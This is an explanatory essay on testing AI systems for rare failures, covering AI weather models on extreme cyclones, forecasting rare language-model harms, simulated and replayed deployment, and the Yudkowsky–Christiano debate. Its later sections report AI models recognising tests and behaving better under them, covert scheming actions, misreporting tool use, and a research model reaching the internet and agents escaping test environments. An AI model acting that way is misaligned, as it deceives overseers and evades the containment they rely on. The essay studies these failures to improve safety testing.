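| Measure | Correlation with Brier score, prediction-market questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions about conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Contradictions between opposite questions | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a college-level exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The exam is a useful comparison because it has nothing to do with forecasting. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which alone would produce some correlation between the two. By the first measure, the combined checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did. A second measure, which compares each contradiction with the random noise expected from a consistent forecaster, predicted accuracy better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

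The conditional check tests whether P(A) × P(B given A) equals the model's answer for A and B together. It did well on both sets of questions, but it looks somewhat better than it is because it was chosen as the best of ten checks after the results were in. The simple check on opposite questions was useless for the news questions, where forecasters who contradicted themselves more were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

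A model's forecasts can also be consistent and wrong. A model that answers 50% to every question never contradicts itself on opposite or reworded questions, but its answers are uninformative. It does fail the conditional check, because its other answers imply a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for two events together, and it answers 0.5. A model that treats every event as a separate coin toss, and so answers 25% for any two together, passes that check too, but its forecasts are just as uninformative. A more realistic danger is a model whose forecasts all follow from one false assumption, such as that a war will end this year.

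Paleka and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when they adjusted a small model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved. A developer who trained a model to pass such checks might therefore make them useless as a test. The researchers have also published 3,000 groups of questions about events up to 2028, which can eventually be used to test whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years.

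### Storms from the archive

Weather forecasters can check a forecast within days, and they have decades of past weather to test against. An AI weather model takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state a few hours later, then uses its own prediction as the next starting point. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Testers can start a model from any date in the archive and compare its forecast with what followed. The forecast does not affect the path a storm takes, unlike a medical treatment, which affects the patient's outcome.

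Each forecast's starting point has only one real outcome, and the weather archive holds few extreme ones. On average, five to seven tropical cyclones a year reach Category 5, the highest class. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of them, testers would need about 300 such storms without a miss. Storms from the training data would not be a fair test, and collecting 300 new ones would take 43 to 60 years.

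Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, got round the shortage by removing strong storms from the training data of an AI weather model, FourCastNet. The data covered 1979 to 2015, and they removed every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. It also removed a quarter of the training data, so for comparison the researchers trained other copies on data from which they had removed a random quarter but no strong storms.

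The researchers trained five copies of the model on each version of the data and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure had dropped below 970 hectopascals. They ran forecasts from two stages of each storm's growth, with 51 slightly different starting states at each stage, so each group of five copies produced 5,100 forecasts per stage.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
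|---|---|
| Complete | Strong growth, though somewhat too weak |
| Random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About the same |
| Strong storms removed everywhere | Pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals |
| Strong storms removed from one ocean only | In that ocean, much better than with none anywhere, but usually worse than with complete data |

The copies trained without strong tropical storms did not extrapolate from weaker ones. When the researchers started them from an already very strong storm, the copies predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the forecast indicated an error. Their training data included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures, but those storms work differently and did not help.

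These copies did about as well as the others at forecasting ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms. A developer who looked only at average scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### Records in one place and records everywhere

Researchers disputed in 2026 whether current models have this weakness. In April, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared several AI models with HRES, the European weather centre's detailed physics-based forecast, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). The AI models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken.

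Two groups replied in October that this comparison was unfair. The AI models each gave a single forecast and had been trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38 or 42 °C, and the local record is 41 °C. A model that predicts the average, 40 °C, will never forecast a record, and a tester who looks only at days when the record fell will always find the forecast two degrees too low. A single physics-based run follows one possible future, so it will predict 42 °C about half the time.

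To avoid this problem, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared ensembles (sets of forecasts meant to cover the range of possible outcomes) for record heat over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the European centre's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2.

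*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles and scored all days, so that false alarms counted as well as missed records. The AI models beat the physics-based ensemble for heat and cold at almost every margin beyond the old record. For wind, their advantage shrank with larger margins and longer forecasts. Rankings could also reverse when the researchers checked the same forecasts against a different reconstruction of the weather, so even a known outcome depends partly on which data testers trust.

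These results weaken the case that AI models generally fail on record-breaking weather, but they don't contradict the experiment with missing cyclones. The models train on data from the whole world, and a local heat record may be an ordinary temperature elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar case in the Dubai area, which received 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours in April 2024. The most in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres, but two AI models predicted more than 50 five days ahead. The training data contained similar storms with as much rain in other places, and the researchers found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones. A storm stronger than any on Earth since 1979 would be a harder test.

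### The operational record

Google DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, has run live since June 2025, and the US National Hurricane Center uses it. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error of 230 kilometres for a storm's position five days ahead, compared with 370 for the European centre's ensemble. By early September 2026, Google DeepMind's forecasts of storm paths had been more accurate that year than the Hurricane Center's official ones in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). In October, the model correctly forecast from the start that Hurricane Isaias would make landfall in the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed to Louisiana, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*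 (Meszaros, 2026).

Alet and colleagues argue that their results challenge the view that machine learning predicts extreme events poorly. But in addition to ordinary weather data, they trained the model on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, which included many strong storms. This is a good way to address a shortage of examples, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a storm more extreme than any in its training data. Sudden strengthening remains hard to predict even for known kinds of storm. At its best setting, the model made about one false alarm or miss for every correct prediction of rapid intensification, though earlier models did worse.

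WeatherNext 2 did not train on the cyclone database. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that the model predicted the location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but still underestimated peak winds. Even if the storms were independent, that result would be compatible with a true share from about 77% to 97%. A whole season of the world's cyclones is a small sample, and developers may retrain the model before the next season.

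### Contradictions or missing storms

Sun and colleagues' 2025 study also allows a direct comparison of the two approaches, because it included a physical consistency check. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds circling a tropical cyclone must roughly balance the pressure difference between its centre and its surroundings. The storms in ERA5 meet this condition. FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and did so about equally whether or not the model had trained on strong storms. The check found a real fault in both versions but did not reveal that one of them could not forecast Category 5 storms. Removing the strong storms from training exposed that failure because the testers knew how the 20 storms had actually developed.

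Training each of the 25 copies took about a week on four GPUs, or roughly 700 GPU-days in total. The researchers had chosen FourCastNet partly because it took much less computation to train than newer models. In their Dubai study, they considered the same experiment too computationally demanding for the larger models. The method also tests specially trained copies rather than the model that forecasters use. Testers can run a consistency check on that model itself and repeat it after every update.

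Testers can also create extreme storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to find small changes to the starting conditions for a forecast of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. With those changes, the forecast storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. Testers could run any number of AI models from the same altered conditions. But the real atmosphere never started from that state, so they could compare the forecasts only with one another or with a physics-based simulation.

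## Language-model agents: cheap to question, costly to let act

A language model's answer can be a failure as soon as it is written, whereas a weather forecast becomes right or wrong only when the weather arrives. If somebody asks how to make a poison and the model gives instructions, a grader can see the failure in the text. When only its answers are being tested, a language model is about as easy to test as a Go program. A query takes seconds, and an answer that only a grader reads harms nobody. The model works from the text it receives, so testers can return to any point in a conversation by submitting the transcript up to that point. The developer can also keep a fixed copy of the model and run many instances in parallel.

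Much of this changes when the model becomes an agent that uses tools to send money, change files or run other programs. Restoring the transcript does not reverse a payment the agent has made. Long tasks also make rollouts slow. If each rollout took a day, the 3,000 rollouts without a failure needed to show a failure rate below 0.1% would take more than eight years with one copy of the agent, or a month with a hundred copies running in parallel.

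Judging what the agent did also becomes harder. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways existing tests had not caught. Each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows the entire run, and restored limited access.

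To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. But a replay did not always produce the same misbehaviour, because the model's choices are partly random and OpenAI could not recreate the surroundings perfectly. By contrast, a list of the moves so far is enough to restore a Go position exactly.

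### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Even for a text-only model, developers typically test with only hundreds or thousands of queries, while widely used models answer billions a day. Showing that fewer than one query in a billion leads to a failure would take about three billion trials without one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate such risks from far smaller samples.

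Their method measures how close each query came to producing a failure. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in a sentence gives the chance that the model would write exactly that sentence. Testers can therefore learn that a query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular harmful answer without generating a million answers. Uesato and colleagues had to look for failures in weaker versions of their agents because the finished ones produced so few, but with a language model, testers can measure the chance of a particular harmful answer even when the query produces a harmless one.

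Write p for the probability that a query produces the failure. Jones and colleagues convert it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score at least ψ. The researchers assume that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect such a line, though other shapes are possible. The researchers find a and b from the ten highest scores in the sample. To find the score that one query in n will reach, they set S equal to 1/n, which gives:

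ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Since a is negative, the score grows with n. Converting it back gives the forecast probability, exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −ln p by the same factor, where p is the riskiest query's chance of producing a harmful answer. Suppose this chance is 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest query in a hundred and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in a thousand. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. For the riskiest query in 10,000, it shrinks by another third to 2.67, a chance of about one in 460. For the riskiest in 100,000, it is 1.78, or about one in 60. Testers who sent the model a thousand of these queries and read one answer to each would almost certainly see no failures.

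Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They tested versions of Anthropic's Claude, using a language model to write 100,000 queries about each substance. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries. They checked the forecasts for the riskiest query against sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and those for the chance of at least one harmful answer against sets of up to 500,000. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries influence the forecast for extreme ones.

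| Forecast | Typical error, line through the ten highest scores | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure for the riskiest query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen risk level | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 20-fold | 320-fold |

These errors are averages on a logarithmic scale, and a few very bad forecasts can dominate them. For the riskiest query, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

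The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when every single query looks safe. If pᵢ is the probability for query i, that chance is one minus the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). With 500,000 queries that each have a one-in-100,000 chance, it is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, although a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. Jones and colleagues therefore also ran a smaller test in which they generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a telltale word. The typical error was only about 1.5-fold, partly because they were forecasting much larger probabilities. But this test took at least a million answers, so it lost much of the method's saving in computation. Measuring the probability of a specific sentence also requires access to the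 model's probabilities, so an outside tester who receives only answers would have to generate many answers to each query instead.

Failures are harder to forecast in agents. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions that assigned a model to various jobs, such as sales or medical advice, and then gave it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for forecasts based on the bell curve. As they point out, a model may choose differently in a quiz than in an open-ended task. The probability that it chooses option B is also easy to read off, but the probability that it takes a damaging course of action over three days depends on everything its tools return along the way.

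The experiments also don't show that the straight line continues to a billion queries. The largest forecasts covered at most a few thousand times as many queries as the sample, because checking larger ones would have been too expensive. All the queries also came from the same source as the sample, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues compare this weakness with those of a deliberate search, which can find failures too rare to matter and miss others by looking in the wrong place. Forecasts and searches are likely to go wrong in different ways, which is a good reason to use both.

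### Simulated tools and simulated customers

Testers can give an agent a simulated bank account to see how it uses the account. ToolEmu, an early system of this kind introduced by Ruan, Dong and colleagues in 2023, used a language model to simulate the tools. When the agent ordered a payment, the model wrote a plausible reply from the bank, so nobody had to build a working copy of each service. People who reviewed the failures ToolEmu found judged that 68.8% could really happen and that the rest were false alarms. As with robots, reviewing reported failures does not reveal the ones the simulation missed. For example, a simulated computer might accept a careless command without any damage when the same command would have destroyed data on a real computer.

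A language model can also play the person the agent is supposed to help. Many researchers test agents this way on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users behaved more alike and cooperated more. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. Many of them also rated the agent more generously than people did. An agent that does well with simulated users may therefore still do badly with an impatient person who forgets to mention the order number.

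Simulated users can make an agent look better or worse than it is, depending on the task. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. An agent's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American English and Indian English, and agents failed in different ways with simulated users than with real people. Testers could correct an overall success rate with a few hundred human conversations, but would need many more to correct it for each group and kind of failure.

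### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used real users' conversations instead of simulating users in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations that software had stripped of identifying details, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content and deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the researchers applied the same checks to real conversations with the new model.

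The method works because a query produces a new reply that a grader can judge without knowing what the user would have written next. A hospital record, by contrast, cannot show how a patient would have responded to a different treatment. In early experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of that agreement comes from the wide range of the rates, since predicting higher rates for common misbehaviour than for rare misbehaviour is enough to raise the correlation. A tougher test compares the simulation with a forecast that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more useful where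 rates had changed substantially, with the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate had changed by at least half. For forbidden content, it also correctly predicted the direction of such changes in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test, which consists of difficult prompts that had caused problems in the past.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic but acts as though it has searched for information. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again in the simulated setting. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from its real rate had to come from the setting. Most of the large errors came from this difference in setting. With a perfect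 copy of the real setting, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

This is encouraging, because engineers can repair a simulated setting more easily than they can predict what people will ask next month. OpenAI says it has since fixed what it suspects was the main fault, a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves real users. The same kind of simulation would have revealed calculator hacking before it reached users with GPT-5.1, although the researchers established this only afterwards. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT during the period they studied, so there is little evidence about how well the method finds new kinds.

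Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. The typical error was 2.44-fold with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent private data.

Replaying conversations is harder when the model works with files and other programs. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools, as in ToolEmu, but gave it much more information and access. The simulator could see what the tools had returned in the original run, execute commands in a copy of the files from that date, look up similar past exchanges, and read from network services without changing anything. They tried this on tasks from about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent.

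A second model, GPT-5.4, then compared a real run with a simulated one to identify the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% with all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing. With all the information, then, GPT-5.4 could barely distinguish simulated runs from real ones. Learned simulators of robots can also produce convincing pictures of the wrong outcome, so it is more important to check whether misbehaviour is equally common in simulated and real runs. When GPT-5.4 repeated employees' tasks with simulated tools, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in the real runs.

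Simulations are likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling, which requires some idea of which conversations are risky. A new ability could also create a danger that no old conversation would reveal.

### Models that recognize a test

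KataGo's reply to an attack did not depend on whether the game was an experiment or a tournament, because the position on the board was the same. A language model, by contrast, may receive clues about a conversation's purpose. If it behaves better when those clues suggest a test, testers will underestimate its failure rate, however many times they repeat the test.

Williams and colleagues measured three signs that GPT-5.2 could recognise a test. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that its behaviour was being tested, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone would check or score its work.

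| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a behaviour test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other aims) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
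| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The copy mostly relied on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The gap between the columns matters because a model that can identify a test when asked may not be thinking about that while it works, although it could also recognize a test without writing this down.

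Replayed conversations largely solve the problem for ordinary use, since they look almost the same as real ones. But testers also want to know how a model would behave if it had a chance to disable its own monitoring. They are unlikely to find many real conversations of that kind, so they have to invent the situation, which reintroduces the clues. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that measures how easily models can identify a particular test. The test's designers can use it to see whether a new version is more convincing.

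Models may recognize tests more often as training progresses. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports that the rate of recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one large training run. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9% in one test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show that one company's models recognize tests more often than another's.

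It is less clear how much recognising a test changes behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes how Apollo and OpenAI trained models to stop taking covert actions, such as hiding information from the people in charge. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. Over the same training, the share of runs in which o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. The researchers think part of the improvement probably came from this greater awareness. Awareness that o3 stated openly cannot explain most of the improvement, because it rose by only 2.2 percentage points while covert actions fell by 12.6. Unstated awareness might explain more, but nobody can count it by reading the model's reasoning.

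Some evidence points to smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that mentioned a test behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues that compared how often 25 models complied with requests in different apparent settings. The difference exceeded 1% in only five models. However, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of tests has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. These findings can both be true because models and tests differ. Even a small average effect would matter if it were concentrated in the most dangerous situations.

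Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 99% of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.01%, which is a hundred times too low. They would need about 30,000 tests, instead of 300, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### When a test reaches the outside world

An agent on a computer can affect things outside its test if the barriers around it fail, whereas a Go program can lose a million games without affecting anything beyond the board. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company now tries to prevent this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after its monitors detected that a research model had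 gained limited access to the internet.

The incident occurred in a training run, but the same kind of barrier protects the outside world during tests. OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured argument that the risk was acceptable. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this argument assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. An incident in July involving the AI company Hugging Face had already shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

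According to EconoTimes, OpenAI now keeps models off the live internet during research and has teams of its own models test the barriers, which it does not claim are unbreakable. A model that gets online anyway sets off an alarm for the security team, and its run halts without anyone having to step in. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. If that system becomes unavailable, output from the most capable research models also stops. Models must pass a safety review before employees can use them with internet access, and another before public release.

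These measures limit how long a failure can last, but stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Failures can also have legal consequences. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state said were at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from testing environments.

The barriers can also make failures harder to find. A sealed test may lack the opportunities that lead to failure or contain signs that it is a test, but a more realistic test, with a real bank account and a live internet connection, would be dangerous. Earlier tests of OpenAI's long-running model missed misbehavior that appeared only when employees gave it real work. OpenAI's approach of giving a few people access first, watching closely and stopping when something goes wrong is a reasonable compromise, as long as people can recover from the first serious failure.

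### Failures that could happen only once

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that the most important AI failure would not meet this condition. If a system tries to overpower humanity and succeeds, nobody will be left to study the mistake and build a better version. Any useful test must therefore happen earlier, on a weaker system or in a setting where the system has no real chance of success. Yudkowsky doubts that good behaviour in those tests would carry over to a system that could succeed. A sufficiently capable system might recognise that it was being watched and behave well until nobody could stop it. It might also have options that no weaker system had, and so expose faults that no earlier test could have found.

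Yudkowsky thinks ordinary science could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. His concern is that first attempts seldom use the methods that later seem obvious. For decades, researchers built neural networks with an S-shaped function called a sigmoid before switching to the ReLU, a simpler function that worked better. The delay was acceptable because a poor network did no harm. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same argument about the divide between the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs.

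Even three million trials without a failure do not show what a system would do with a real opportunity to seize control if none of the trials gave it one.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that people would have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures, and he says Yudkowsky often treats the two claims as one. Researchers can build small models of the failures they fear and study deception in systems too weak to do serious harm. Failing to solve deception there would at least show them that they have a problem, and solving it would let them see other problems that deception might have hidden.

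Christiano also expects AI to become more capable gradually. Before any system could overpower humanity with an extraordinary new technology, others would probably have caused harm in more ordinary ways or greatly accelerated research, including safety research. He doubts that a system could hide its abilities for long, because training constantly favours systems that do impressive things. Developers also keep training their systems as the abilities grow, so no system has to go from simple, safe tasks to dangerous ones without training in between.

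He concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures may not force them to solve it in time. He also thinks the period between weak and very strong AI could be short, and that this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder scientifically. A laboratory might have a convincing small-scale demonstration of a failure and still go ahead, because nobody could prove that the same failure would occur at full scale.

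They disagree about whether failures in weaker or confined systems have the same causes as a failure that nobody could survive. If the causes are the same, testers can study them while people can still recover from mistakes. If new causes appear only at the critical level of ability, success in every earlier test may be misleading. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* includes an intermediate scenario, in which AI improves gradually and predictably until it can do research by itself and then jumps to superintelligence. Earlier experiments would then be reliable guides only until the jump, when people would need them most.

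Some of the evidence supports Christiano. Apollo and OpenAI produced covert behaviour in existing models, measured it, and reduced it across many tests by training against only one kind of it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya see current models as a chance to study metagaming directly. When OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved, the company recovered and learned from it. The Go results are mixed. The cyclic adversary learned against weak versions of KataGo before it could beat strong ones, so some faults persist as ability grows. But the passing attack stopped working once KataGo searched a little more deeply, and when a fault disappears with greater ability, testers can learn little from it about the faults that might replace it.

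Other evidence supports Yudkowsky. Researchers in the same anti-scheming experiment were unsure how much of the improvement was real, because the models had also become more aware of being tested. The long-running model's new failures came with a new ability, persistence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* cites a similar problem, "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability", as a reason why safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

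The missing-cyclone experiment is relevant to both positions. A model that does well in ordinary conditions but fails on Category 5 storms shows the kind of failure Yudkowsky fears. But Sun and colleagues discovered this failure safely, by withholding strong storms from copies of the model. Researchers could similarly develop a safety test for AI agents using only older models, use it to forecast the failures of a newer model they had not yet examined, and then check the forecast. Williams and colleagues did something close to this with neighbouring versions of GPT-5, although they warn that their results are not evidence of how well the method would work if models' capabilities suddenly increased.

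A long series of successful forecasts would strengthen Christiano's case, but each new generation of models provides only one data point. Even if the tests carried over correctly for 20 generations in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of their failing at the next would be 14%. That limit also assumes that the step to a system nobody could stop is like the 20 steps before it, which Yudkowsky disputes.
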